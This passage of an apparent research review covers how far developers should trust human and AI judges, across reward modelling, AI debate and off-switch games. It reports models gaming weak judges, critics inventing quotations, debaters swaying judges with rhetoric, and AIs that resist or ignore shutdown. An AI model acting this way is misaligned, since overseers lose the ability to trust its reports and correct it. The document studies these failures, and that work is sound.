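f(x̂) ≥ a(x̂) − C ≥ a(x*) − C ≥ f(x*) − 2C

The AI that picks the highest-rated outcome therefore loses at most 2C. But this speaker thinks people's ratings are "spectacularly far off" from what they want in some situations, so C would be enormous. The AI would end up pursuing high ratings rather than what people want, and a powerful enough AI could get high ratings by seizing control of whatever the raters see.

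An average error can hide such a case. Suppose there are 1,000 possible answers, each with a true value of 0, and raters score all of them correctly except one, which they overrate by 10 points. The average error is only 0.01. Suppose also that a model starts out giving all the answers equally often and is trained with the usual penalty for moving away from its starting point. Training multiplies the overrated answer's probability by exp(10/λ) before rescaling, where λ is the strength of the penalty. The model then gives that answer 0.7% of the time if λ is 5, and 96% of the time if λ is 1. The loss is modest if the answer is merely worthless, but if it is disastrous, even 0.7% may be too often.

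The dispute is therefore about how large the worst errors are, how much damage they do, and how hard the training pushes towards high ratings. With Wang's smallest judge, training made the model worse at its task while its approval rose to almost 100%. But experiments with small models on school maths can't settle whether a much more capable model would seize control of its raters' screens. The success of current chatbots doesn't settle it either, because the doubt is about situations that raters haven't yet met.

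### Options for tasks that people judge badly

The simplest policy is to use every label in full. This costs no extra money and loses no data, but it errs towards overestimating raters. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that it may be reasonable when one answer is clearly better than another. On harder tasks, the model can learn the raters' shared mistakes, and the developer may not notice, because human evaluators who make the same mistakes will rate the trained model highly.

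If the raters are sound, discounting their labels underestimates what they can express. If a rater picks the better of two answers with probability p, the right weight for their verdict is ln(p/(1 − p)). That is 0.85 for a rater who is right 70% of the time, 0 for one who is guessing, and −0.41 for one who is right 40% of the time. A developer who only shrinks weights towards zero can ignore a misleading rater, but learning from that rater requires a negative weight. Horter and colleagues' experiments on cognitive bias showed that it also matters which labels are discounted.

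Developers could give less weight to inconsistent raters or to low-confidence labels. Removing inconsistent raters would have made the PluriHarms verdicts stricter, but Ghafouri and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether this produces a better reward model. Keeping only confident labels, as Baig and colleagues did, raises agreement but discards the cases people find difficult, which may be where the model needs guidance. If the raters are a panel with authority, removing people for either reason also changes who decides.

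Developers can also send difficult tasks to experts. This corrects for ordinary raters' lack of knowledge, but experts' time is expensive, and developers may overestimate them too. Whether it works depends on why the experts disagree. The physicists could find their errors by recalculating, and the safety researchers could clear up a misreading by talking. The psychiatrists disagreed about what makes a reply good, and they still disagreed after their calibration session. A developer that needs a stand-in could choose the psychiatrist whose standard it prefers, but one that needs a witness would need evidence about what happens to users afterwards.

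Finally, a developer can avoid weak ratings by training only on tasks that people or computers can check, and hoping that the skill carries over to harder ones. This discards whatever raters know about the harder tasks, so it errs towards underestimating the raters.

There is some evidence that training on an automatic score can reduce reliance on weak human judgment. *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026) trained a model to write research proposals using an automatic score as a stand-in for their quality. Graduate students with reviewing experience then compared its proposals with ones derived from published papers. The model's proposals won 25 comparisons, tied 10 and lost 25, and they did better than proposals from a model that had only been prompted. But the three judges for each pair were unanimous only 5–12% of the time, so the evaluation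 still depended on the weak human judgment that the training method was meant to avoid.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (August 2026) had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour that public tests can measure, such as deception and sycophancy. The best methods also reduced misbehaviour on a test the agents hadn't trained for and in longer audit conversations, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* cautions that such audits only approximate real misbehaviour, and that the researchers didn't test whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks.

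Bowkis and colleagues accept that skills may transfer from easy tasks to hard ones, but they doubt that developers could tell whether this had happened. If people can't judge a model's work on the hard task, they can't directly measure how well its training on the easy one has carried over. For example, a model might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests without learning to design a test that detects a dishonest model.

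One proposal is to practise on tasks that an expert can judge but a non-expert can't. A developer could train a model using only what the non-expert can check, then ask the expert how well it does on the rest. Completed research projects that are too recent to be in the model's training data could serve the same purpose, because their results are known. Either test would measure how much a developer loses by ignoring non-experts' verdicts on work that is harder to judge, and how much the developer loses by trusting them.

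## Judges in debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems whose work they can't check unaided. Two systems argue for opposite answers and attack each other's arguments, and a judge picks the winner. In training, the winner gets the reward, so the developer has to decide how far to trust the judge's verdict. A developer who trusts it too much rewards systems for fooling the judge, while one who trusts it too little throws away true answers the judge could confirm.

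### What debate asks of a judge

Suppose one system, Alice, claims that none of a program's 1,024 lines is dangerous. The judge has no time to read them all. The other system, Bob, replies that one line is dangerous and names the half of the program it is in, then the half of that half, and so on. After ten steps one line is left, and the judge only has to read that. If Alice is lying, Bob can lead the judge to the line that proves it. If she is telling the truth, every line he could choose is harmless, and he should lose.

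The judge therefore has to be right about whichever line comes up. A judge who misreads 1% of lines would misread about ten of these, and Bob needs only one of them to defeat a true claim. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), an early formal model of debate, assumed an idealised judge. It left open how quickly debate becomes less reliable as the judge gets worse, and suggested measuring how much the payoffs could change before the other side would win.

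### Letting the challenger overturn answers

Debate is a shortcut through a long calculation in which the judge would otherwise have to answer every question. If the judge makes systematic errors, the full calculation can go wrong too, and a better shortcut doesn't help. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposed changing the rules to allow for such errors. He assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but not that anyone knows which ones. If H(x) is the judge's answer to question x, and μ is the distribution that the questions come from, the assumption is

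Pr(H(x) is wrong) ≤ ε, for x drawn from μ

Alice still tries to prove a claim and Bob still tries to stop her, but Bob can now choose a rule that marks at most a fraction ε of questions. If the debate reaches a marked question, he can replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes. When both sides have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only if she has an argument that survives errors in any ε-fraction of the judge's answers.

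False claims lose under these rules because Bob can mark exactly the questions the judge gets wrong and correct them all. The debate then runs as if the judge never made a mistake. This works only if ε is at least the judge's true error rate.

For example, suppose there are 1,000 equally likely questions and the judge is wrong about eight of them. Alice has several arguments for her claim. Any one would be enough, and no two use the same question, so Bob has to overturn at least one answer in each. If her claim is false, every argument the judge accepts must contain at least one of the eight wrong answers, so she can have at most eight such arguments.

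| ε | Answers Bob can overturn | Accepted arguments Alice needs | Can a false claim win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 0.5% | 5 | 6 | Yes |
| 0.8% (the truth) | 8 | 9 | No |
| 5% | 50 | 51 | No |

A developer who sets ε too low overestimates the judge and lets false claims through. Setting it too high underestimates the judge, so true claims go unproved unless Alice has very many ways to support them. The worst result of underestimating the judge is that the developer learns nothing, as with Jonnavittula and Losey's choice sets.

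Many true claims have no backup arguments. Alice's claim about the program depends on all 1,024 answers, so Bob can defeat it by overturning any one of them. Also, a high ε is cautious only if Alice has to prove the claim that would be dangerous to accept if it were false. If she fails to prove that a system is safe, the developer can hold it back, but a high ε makes her warning harder to establish when she has to prove that the system is dangerous.

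### Which questions count

The proposal doesn't specify which questions ε refers to, and Irving calls it misleading without that detail. The distribution μ could cover the questions people normally face, or those that come up once debaters have learned to play well. If a judge is wrong about 1% of ordinary questions, the chance of at least one error in 20 questions drawn at random is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. But debaters don't draw questions at random. They could steer towards strange questions that people rarely face, and the judge could be wrong about all 20.

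Suppose a developer finds that the judge is wrong about 1% of ordinary questions, but lets Bob overturn the judge's answers to 1% of the questions that arise in debates. The judge could be wrong about all of those, in which case the developer would have greatly overestimated the judge, and Bob could correct only one answer in a hundred.

The developer could instead let Bob overturn 1% of ordinary questions, which might include every strange question the debaters can reach. But Bob could then also overturn every question in any specialised subject that makes up less than 1% of ordinary questions, so Alice could prove nothing about that subject, even to an expert judge.

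In a comment on Irving's post, Wei Dai gave an extreme example of this second problem. The judge is an oracle that knows whether any computer program will eventually stop, and the debate is about one particular program. Only a tiny fraction of the oracle's answers bear on that program, so Bob can overturn every one of those. Alice then can't win unless she can prove the answer without the oracle.

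Irving notes that a developer can always watch trained debaters to find out which questions they ask, but may not know the distribution of ordinary questions. The limit on the judge's errors is still an assumption with either distribution.

Bob's rule is also far too large to write down, because it has to cover every possible question. Irving therefore proposes saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate. The developer can ask Cliff whether to overturn any given answer, and resets him after each question so that his replies don't depend on earlier ones. Before the debate continues, the developer tests Cliff on questions drawn from μ to check that he doesn't overturn too many answers.

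*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, says the idea comes from cross-examination, which Barnes and Christiano proposed in 2020 after finding that debaters could win by using ambiguous language. In Irving's version, Cliff has to predict a lot about where the judge might go wrong, which Irving says could be very hard.

### Can anyone measure ε?

Wei Dai also asked how anyone could check ε by experiment, since many of the questions people would want a judge to answer have no known answers. Irving replied that a developer could sometimes get better answers by spending more, for example on teams of experts with plenty of time, and compare the judge's answers with those. This would give some idea of ε if the developer also knew μ, though he conceded that knowing μ is hard. The comparison can't reveal mistakes that the experts share with the judge, so it will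 probably make the judge seem more accurate than they are.

Irving also suggested raising ε until debate stops making progress on the task, then lowering it slightly. This gives the developer the largest safety margin that still lets debate make progress, but nothing ensures that it covers the judge's real error rate. Irving acknowledged that this option "isn't amazing".

The error rate may also be highest on the questions that matter most. In another discussion, Irving pointed out that many organisations plan to use debate or similar methods to supervise automated safety research, and that people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes. If judges lean towards optimism whenever they are asked whether a scheme will work, their accuracy on other subjects is weak evidence that these verdicts are right.

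A third commenter on Irving's post, RogerDearnaley, objected to treating people's error rate as a single number. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or under stress, and a manipulator can push their mistakes in a chosen direction. An ε measured with honest debaters could therefore be too low for debaters who have learned to manipulate.

### People judging debates

Experiments with human judges have mostly measured verdicts on whole debates, so their error rates are not estimates of ε, which concerns the small questions inside a debate. The experiments do show how much debate helps compared with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge can usually question the adviser.

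In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the AI systems could read a text that the judges couldn't. Judges with a single adviser sometimes accepted a wrong answer without any plausible evidence. If the adviser showed them no contrary evidence, they had no good way to tell whether it was hiding some or none existed. In debates, an opponent could supply that evidence. Most wrong verdicts in debates came from the truthful debater performing poorly, mainly by choosing weak quotations.

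Judges who already hold opinions are a harder test for debate. *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025) notes that someone who rightly believes that masks protect against COVID-19 may still misjudge a claim about how homemade cloth masks compare with surgical ones. On such claims, judges' verdicts were about 10 percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, though the gain was smaller for sceptical judges.

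Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, studied prior beliefs with 507 people and ten scientific or technical topics. About half the people in each group began with a false general belief about their topic, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. In the debate group, each person chose between a true and a false statement on a more specific point, read two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate it, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a separate group that questioned a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

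The rise is statistically significant, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing. Some of the rise could have come from people abandoning a false belief and then guessing. The percentages fit groups of 92 and 80 people, and if those were the sizes, chance could easily have produced the nine-point difference in final accuracy between debate and consultancy. After reading a debate, people were still wrong 42% of the time. A developer who treated these verdicts as settled would greatly overestimate the judges, but ignoring the verdicts would lose some information.

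After the debate, Carro and colleagues also asked some people about a different point on the same subject, to see whether the correction carried over. Accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after. The second figure is close to the result for the debated point, but was not significantly better than chance. The debaters had fixed positions and were not trained to exploit judges, so, as Carro and colleagues acknowledge, the results concern average performance and not the worst case that Irving's protocol addresses.

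### When style moves the verdict

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether debaters could win votes through presentation. They had 369 people each read one AI debate about a detective story and decide which of two suspects was guilty. Both debaters had to keep to the facts of the story. In most debates, one debater also used one of four rhetorical styles meant to exploit a known bias in human judgment. That debater was sometimes accusing the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect.

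The styles shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards the side using them. Accuracy would therefore differ by about 17 points between debates where only the truthful side used such a style and debates where only the other side did. The estimates for the four styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own, so it's unclear from this study which of them work.

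Liu and colleagues kept only styled debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges towards the style and none away from it. This filter probably makes 8.6 points an overestimate of the average effect of such styles. But training would also select for whatever sways the judge, so the filtered debates may be closer to what trained debaters would produce.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order may not explain the difference, because there were only four stories and the order was fixed within each. The truthful side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, and the stories where it spoke second may have been harder.

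Only 30% of people correctly identified which side had used a biased style. Those who did chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the style may have protected them, but they answered this question after giving their verdict, and people who had already rejected an argument may have been more likely to call it biased. People whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Liu and colleagues suggest that checklists or explicit criteria could direct judges' attention to such evidence, but they haven't tested this.

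These results support the objection to a single ε. If a developer measured people's error rate on plainly argued debates and then trained debaters to win, the debaters could learn styles that make judges err more often than the developer measured. The developer would then overestimate the judges, even if the original measurement was accurate.

### Trusting an answer after checking it

In practice, a judge may already know which answer the AI prefers and expect it to be right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied how this affects people's judgment. They began by reanalysing an influential 2022 experiment in which Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a chatbot answered difficult questions better than either the people or the chatbot alone. That looked like evidence that people can catch an AI's mistakes by questioning it.

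On questions of factual knowledge, however, Recchia and colleagues found that people did worse when they had longer conversations with the chatbot. They sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong, and they did best when they sent none. This fits a strategy of answering the questions you know and accepting the chatbot's answer to the rest. But harder questions could also have led to longer conversations, so the pattern doesn't prove that people used this strategy.

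If a person and a chatbot together outscored either one alone, that would be little evidence that the person can oversee the chatbot. Suppose the person knows 30% of the answers and the chatbot is right 75% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person answers the questions they know and accepts the chatbot's answers to the rest, the pair scores 30% + 0.7 × 75%, or 82.5%, although the person never checks anything the chatbot says. Once the chatbot knows everything the person knows, the pair scores only what the chatbot would score alone.

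Recchia and colleagues then tested 192 people on questions about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban that few of them could answer unaided. The AI was right on 75% of the questions when asked directly. People who talked to it freely were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than if they had just accepted its answers. Another group first read a short AI-written argument for each of the two possible answers, a debate with one turn per side. This group was right 73% of the time, not significantly different from the AI alone.

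A longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (2025), breaks these results down further. People who read both arguments moved less towards the AI's answer and were more accurate when that answer was wrong. But the study found no evidence that the arguments made people better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. The arguments seem to have made people more sceptical in general, which helps when the AI is wrong and does some harm when it is right.

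In the main experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on the same subjects. For each question, they saw an AI's answer, knowing that such answers were usually right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received research suggestions from the same AI. The suggestions didn't help, as people with them were right 73% of the time and people without them 74%, while accepting every AI answer would have given 75%.

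After their research, people were on average more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. Many said they had found nothing to contradict it. On the questions the AI got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of its suggestions would have led a non-expert towards the right answer. Here, a developer who reasonably gave more weight to a verdict after 20 minutes of research than to a quick one would have put more trust in some of the AI's mistakes.

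The experiments don't show that full debate would fail in the same way. Recchia and colleagues tested only simple forms of help, and an opponent who knew about the mistake might have pointed out the contradiction people missed. They recommend that researchers compare any new method with simply showing people the AI's preferred answer. The consultancy baseline in most debate experiments is easier to beat, because the adviser has to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

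### Panels of human judges

Several judges may do better than one if their mistakes differ. UK AISI asks in its agenda whether it would help to pool raters' verdicts, weight them by confidence, or let raters discuss them first. Carro and colleagues tried all three with people who had read debates. With simple majority voting, group accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by each person's stated confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before people talked and 62.2% afterwards.

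Voting added only a little, because the individual judges in these groups were already right about 61% of the time after the debate. If three judges with that accuracy made independent mistakes, their majority would be right 66% of the time, so the weighted result is about what a simple majority vote could achieve. Carro and colleagues formed the groups from data they had already collected, and they describe their panel results as preliminary.

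Judges' confidence seems to be useful information. When people reported a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75% of their verdicts were correct, compared with about 56% of the rest. The log-odds formula for weighting raters gives a confident verdict about four and a half times the weight of the others. A developer who counts all verdicts equally therefore underestimates confident judges and overestimates hesitant ones. But this applies only to debates. With a single adviser, people became more confident without becoming more accurate, so giving their confident verdicts extra weight could reward the adviser for being persuasive.

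### Weaker AI models as judges

Developers may prefer AI judges because training needs far more verdicts than people can give. Carro and colleagues repeated their debates with AI judges that were less capable than the debaters, and the results differed from those with human judges. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after it read the debates. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this was not quite statistically significant. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, slightly worse than guessing.

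These models probably knew many of the answers from their training data, so they had less to learn from debate than people did. Carro and colleagues also instructed AI judges to hold false beliefs, to make them more like misinformed people. But they told the same judges to change their minds if given strong enough reasons, so some of the results may reflect how the models handled conflicting instructions.

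Panels of AI judges were no more dependable. Expanding a panel from three judges to seven did not significantly improve results. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. In panels of identical models, a judge in the minority gave up a correct answer more often than a wrong one. A developer who counts seven copies of one model as seven independent opinions will overestimate the panel's reliability. Discussion did help panels of seven judges built from different models and given different personas, raising accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%.

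*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied which mistakes AI judges make. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In consultancy, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. Debate improved the verdicts in three of the five pairings of debater and judge, by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. In those three, the share of wrong solutions that the judge approved fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points, while the share of correct solutions that it rejected barely changed.

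In training, approving a wrong solution is usually worse than rejecting a correct one. Elasky and colleagues point out that the first error teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while the second only withholds a reward. This is a reason to assume an AI judge approves too much. But one of their judges, Claude Opus 4.5, tended to reject correct solutions when it saw them without arguments, and debate mainly led it to accept more of them. Discounting all the judges' approvals equally would have made this judge worse.

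Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked what the critic wrote. In the two pairings where debate failed, adding a critic made the judge do less checking. For example, the judge gpt-oss-20B checked the solution for itself in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. A developer could test for both conditions before relying on debate. Because the evidence covers only five pairings, these conditions are a well-supported hypothesis rather than a general rule.

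### Training against a weak AI judge

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model to solve maths problems, using approval from a weaker Gemini judge as the reward. When the model trained without a critic, it learned to exploit the judge, as Wang's small models had done with theirs, so the judge became steadily worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the model's solutions contained commentary that impersonated the judge or a critic.

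In debate training, the same model also learned to act as a critic and was rewarded in that role whenever the judge rejected the solution. The judge's accuracy stayed stable for much longer. At its best, the model solved 74.7% of new problems, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded it using the correct answers. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between those last two results, and the model kept most of its improvement as training continued. On real tasks without known answers, this stability may matter more than the two-point gain, because the developer couldn't tell when to stop training.

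Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The weakened judge deteriorated quickly without a critic and more slowly with one. Letting the model answer the critic slowed the decline further and brought the model's accuracy almost to the level it had reached with the stronger judge and no reply. The extra reply had made no difference with the stronger judge. Elasky and colleagues also found that further replies rarely changed a verdict. Overestimating an AI judge could therefore lead a developer to leave out a round of debate that the judge needs, while underestimating it mainly wastes computing power.

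Because the judge was weakened, the critic could also gain by bluffing. It invented quotations and falsely accused the model of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed it. Kenton and colleagues had told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but the reward for getting solutions rejected overrode that instruction. The judge could also be too hard to persuade of the truth. A critic rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict improved only slowly.

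Even the stronger judge favoured long critiques. In early experiments with no word limit, the critic wrote more and more and won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably lead models to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the debaters. They limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words, which kept training stable. Choosing a limit involves guessing what the judge can handle, since a generous limit assumes that the judge won't be swayed by padding, and a strict one prevents the critic from explaining subtle errors that the judge might have understood.

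## Deciding when to defer to the overseer

A debate judge decides which system gets the reward. In other settings, a person decides whether an AI may act at all, but the AI may be able to act without permission. If the AI decides whether to obey based on how reliable it thinks the person is, underestimating the person is usually the more dangerous error, because an AI that discounts the person's judgment follows its own plan instead.

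### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a very small version of this decision. A robot's goal is to do what is best for a person, but it is unsure how much the person would value some action. It can bypass the person and act at once, for example by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can tell the person its plan and wait for them to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

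The robot's incentive to wait, Δ, is the value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative. If U is the action's value to the person and π(U) is the probability that the person allows it, then

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0)

A perfectly rational person allows the action only when it is good for them. Waiting then keeps every good outcome and removes every bad one, so Δ is never negative. Δ is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad for the person, even if the robot is very confident that the action is good.

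The robot's incentive to defer shrinks as the person becomes less reliable. Someone who pressed the off switch at random would stop good actions as often as bad ones, so the robot would have no reason to wait for their decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. They think it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch, because the car has fairly good information about what it should do and the toddler can't judge its driving.

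### When the AI misjudges the person

Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The person judges it correctly with probability q, whichever way it would turn out, and can veto it at no cost. The two choices are worth:

- Acting alone: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- Deferring: 0.6 × 10 × q − 0.4 × 10 × (1 − q) = 10q − 4

The AI therefore defers only if it believes that q is above 0.6. Mistaken beliefs have these results:

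| True q | AI's belief about q | What the AI does | Value of acting alone | Value of deferring | Loss from the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.55 | Acts alone | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.55 | 0.9 | Defers | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | Defers | 2 | −2 | 4 |

As long as the person does at least as well as a coin toss, wrongly deferring loses at most 1, while wrongly acting alone can lose up to 4. This asymmetry disappears if the person is systematically wrong. With a q of 0.2, they veto most good actions and approve most bad ones, and at a q of 0, deferring loses 6.

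Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model of human error leaves this case out. They use the Boltzmann formula with two options, the action and the off switch, so the person always does at least as well as chance and rarely errs when much is at stake. With β at 1 (their β is the reciprocal of the one used here) and 10 units at stake, the person would choose wrongly about once in 22,000 times. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) instead gives the person a fixed probability of acting rationally, which is closer to the example above.

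The threshold of 0.6 is also the AI's own chance of being right if it acts alone. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, the AI should defer exactly when the person is more likely to be right than it is. Overconfidence therefore does the same damage as underestimating the person. If the AI thinks the action is 95% likely to be good when the true figure is 60%, it will overrule someone who is right 90% of the time, and lose 3.

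A designer could make the AI less sure of itself, but in simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty gave it more reason to wait but made it less useful, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

Underestimating the person leads to harmful action only when the AI is optimistic about its plan. If the action were instead 60% likely to be bad, an AI that wrongly thought q was 0.55 would switch itself off. It would again lose 3 compared with deferring to a person whose q is 0.9, but the loss would come from doing nothing.

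This explains why Ghosal and colleagues' advice to underestimate β during learning doesn't carry over to the off-switch game. A learner that discounts a person's choices stays unsure, and with a good fallback it can ask or hold back. In the off-switch game, a low estimate rules out asking.

An AI that acts alone also gets no evidence that it has misjudged the person, because about 60% of its actions turn out well whatever q is. If it deferred and could see the results, about 93% of approved actions would turn out well if q is 0.9, but only 65% if q is 0.55. Over ten rounds, deferring to the less reliable person would lose 5 in total and teach the AI something about that person, while ignoring the more reliable one would lose 30 and give the AI no reason to stop.

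### Orders that look like mistakes

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies orders instead of vetoes. At each step a person orders an action, and the robot either follows the order or does what it thinks the person would really prefer. It learns what the person wants only from the orders. With a correct prior and a correct model of the person, the best such robot never does worse on average than one that always obeys. If the person makes mistakes, it does better by sometimes disobeying. A less reliable person's orders are less informative, so the robot's advantage grows more slowly, but it eventually becomes larger.

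Milli and colleagues prove that a wrong β can change what the best robot does, because β determines how much weight an order has against the prior. For example, the robot in the dishwashing kitchen is 90% sure that people want their cups emptied, but its owner, whose β is 3, repeatedly orders it to keep the cup upright. If the right choice is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, the log-odds in favour of "keep upright" after n such orders are −2.2 + βn, where β is the value the robot assumes. A robot that assumes the correct β obeys the first order, while one that assumes a β of 1 doesn't obey until the third.

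A robot that uses maximum likelihood has no such delay. It picks whichever reward makes the orders most probable and ignores the prior, so it obeys the first order in this example whatever β it assumes. Milli and colleagues prove that a wrong β never changes this robot's actions, as long as the person follows the Boltzmann model. For this reason, they suggest designers may prefer it to the theoretically best robot.

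The robot can also underestimate a person because it doesn't know everything they care about. Suppose a robot carrying coffee can take a fast, medium or slow route, and its model of the owner's preferences includes only speed. The owner orders the medium route because it avoids a laptop. Under the robot's model, the fast route is best if the owner likes speed, and the slow one is best if they dislike it. The medium route is never the single best choice, so the order looks like a mistake to the robot.

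In Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots whose list of features left out some that mattered to the person disobeyed too often, and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose list included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they would have with the correct list, but still did better than a robot that always obeyed. In this setting, it is safer to assume the person may care about too many things than too few.

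Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders unconditionally. For each one, it checks whether it would have chosen the same action if that had been the only order it had seen. A maximum-likelihood robot with the right features should nearly always pass, so one that often fails should keep obeying. In simulations, this helped robots with missing features and did not harm the others.

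They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that designers should for now "err on the side of obedience". Obedience loses the most when people are systematically wrong, but the experiments didn't include anyone like that because all the simulated people followed the Boltzmann model.

### When a high opinion of the person is not enough

An AI can ignore a shutdown order even if it thinks the person is almost always right. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows this with errors in the reward function. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a robot tries to maximise a reward that only the person knows. In Carey's example, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth either 2 or −50, with even odds, and the person knows which. In 10% of cases, a programmer's sign error makes the AI count the −50 as +54,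 and the AI is certain that its formula is correct.

The faulty AI always takes the risky action, because it expects at least 2 from it. It therefore gets −50 in 5% of games, which lowers its average by 2.5, more than it can gain in all the other games together.

Adding a shutdown button doesn't help. The faulty AI calculates that shutting down is worth less than continuing in every case, so it concludes that no sensible person would order it. The AI assumes that the person makes mistakes less than 1% of the time, but it has to treat the shutdown order as one of them. Raising its estimate of the person's reliability wouldn't change this unless the estimate ruled out error entirely.

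If the programmers hard-code the AI to obey shutdown orders, the average rises to 0.9. The person orders the safe action and shuts the AI down if it does anything else. But a faulty AI will avoid the situations in which the button works if it can. Carey considers rewarding the AI for shutting down, but a large reward makes even a correctly programmed AI shut down and achieve nothing. Giving it exactly the reward it would otherwise have received works if avoiding the button lowers its reward, but fails if avoiding the button raises its reward even slightly.

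Milli and colleagues' test can miss such errors too. Carey describes an AI that can't tell two of its actions apart and always performs the worse one. It sees the person choose what looks like the same action every time, so it predicts every order perfectly and passes the test. If the better action was shutting down, the AI will permanently ignore shutdown orders. Carey recommends a small, separate shutdown module that programmers can verify even if the rest of the system is faulty. He thinks it's feasible to design an AI with no incentive to remove the module, but he doesn't give a design.

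### What the AI knows and the person doesn't

In 2025, Garber and colleagues extended the off-switch game by dropping the assumption that the AI and the person see the same things. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), they found that private information can lead even an aligned AI to resist shutdown.

The earlier example shows how this could happen. Suppose the AI runs a test that raises its estimate that the action is good from 60% to 95%, and it can't show the result to a person whose q is 0.9. Acting alone is now worth 9 and deferring is worth 8.5, so an AI that cares only about the person's interests will bypass them. If the test is worthless, the probability is still 60%, and bypassing the person loses 3 compared with deferring. To justify risking a loss of 3 for a gain of 0.5, the AI would need to be at least 86% sure the test was sound. It could make the opposite mistake about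 the person by assuming they vetoed the action only because they hadn't seen enough, much as it might explain away a rater's complaint.

*Human Control* (2023) proves that an AI of the kind Carey studied will accept shutdown under four conditions. Two of these are that the AI knows everything the person observed and that the person never asks for an unnecessary shutdown. The proof therefore doesn't cover a nervous overseer who sometimes stops a harmless action.

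Consulting people also takes time. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) considers how the best strategy changes when sending a message reduces the payoff. If consulting the person in the example reduced the payoff by 1, the AI would defer only if it believed q was above 0.7. If the AI has other ways to learn what the person wants, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that it may disable the switch, gather the information and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) repeats this warning and argues that deference also weakens when the person is irrational or the AI is overconfident.

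### Deference as a fixed rule

One reply is that an AI should accept being stopped whatever it thinks of the person's competence. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) formalizes a version of this idea by giving the AI a small set of separate goals, including keeping the off switch working, and ranking them in strict order. No amount of success at an ordinary task can then outweigh keeping the switch working, even if the AI is certain what people want.

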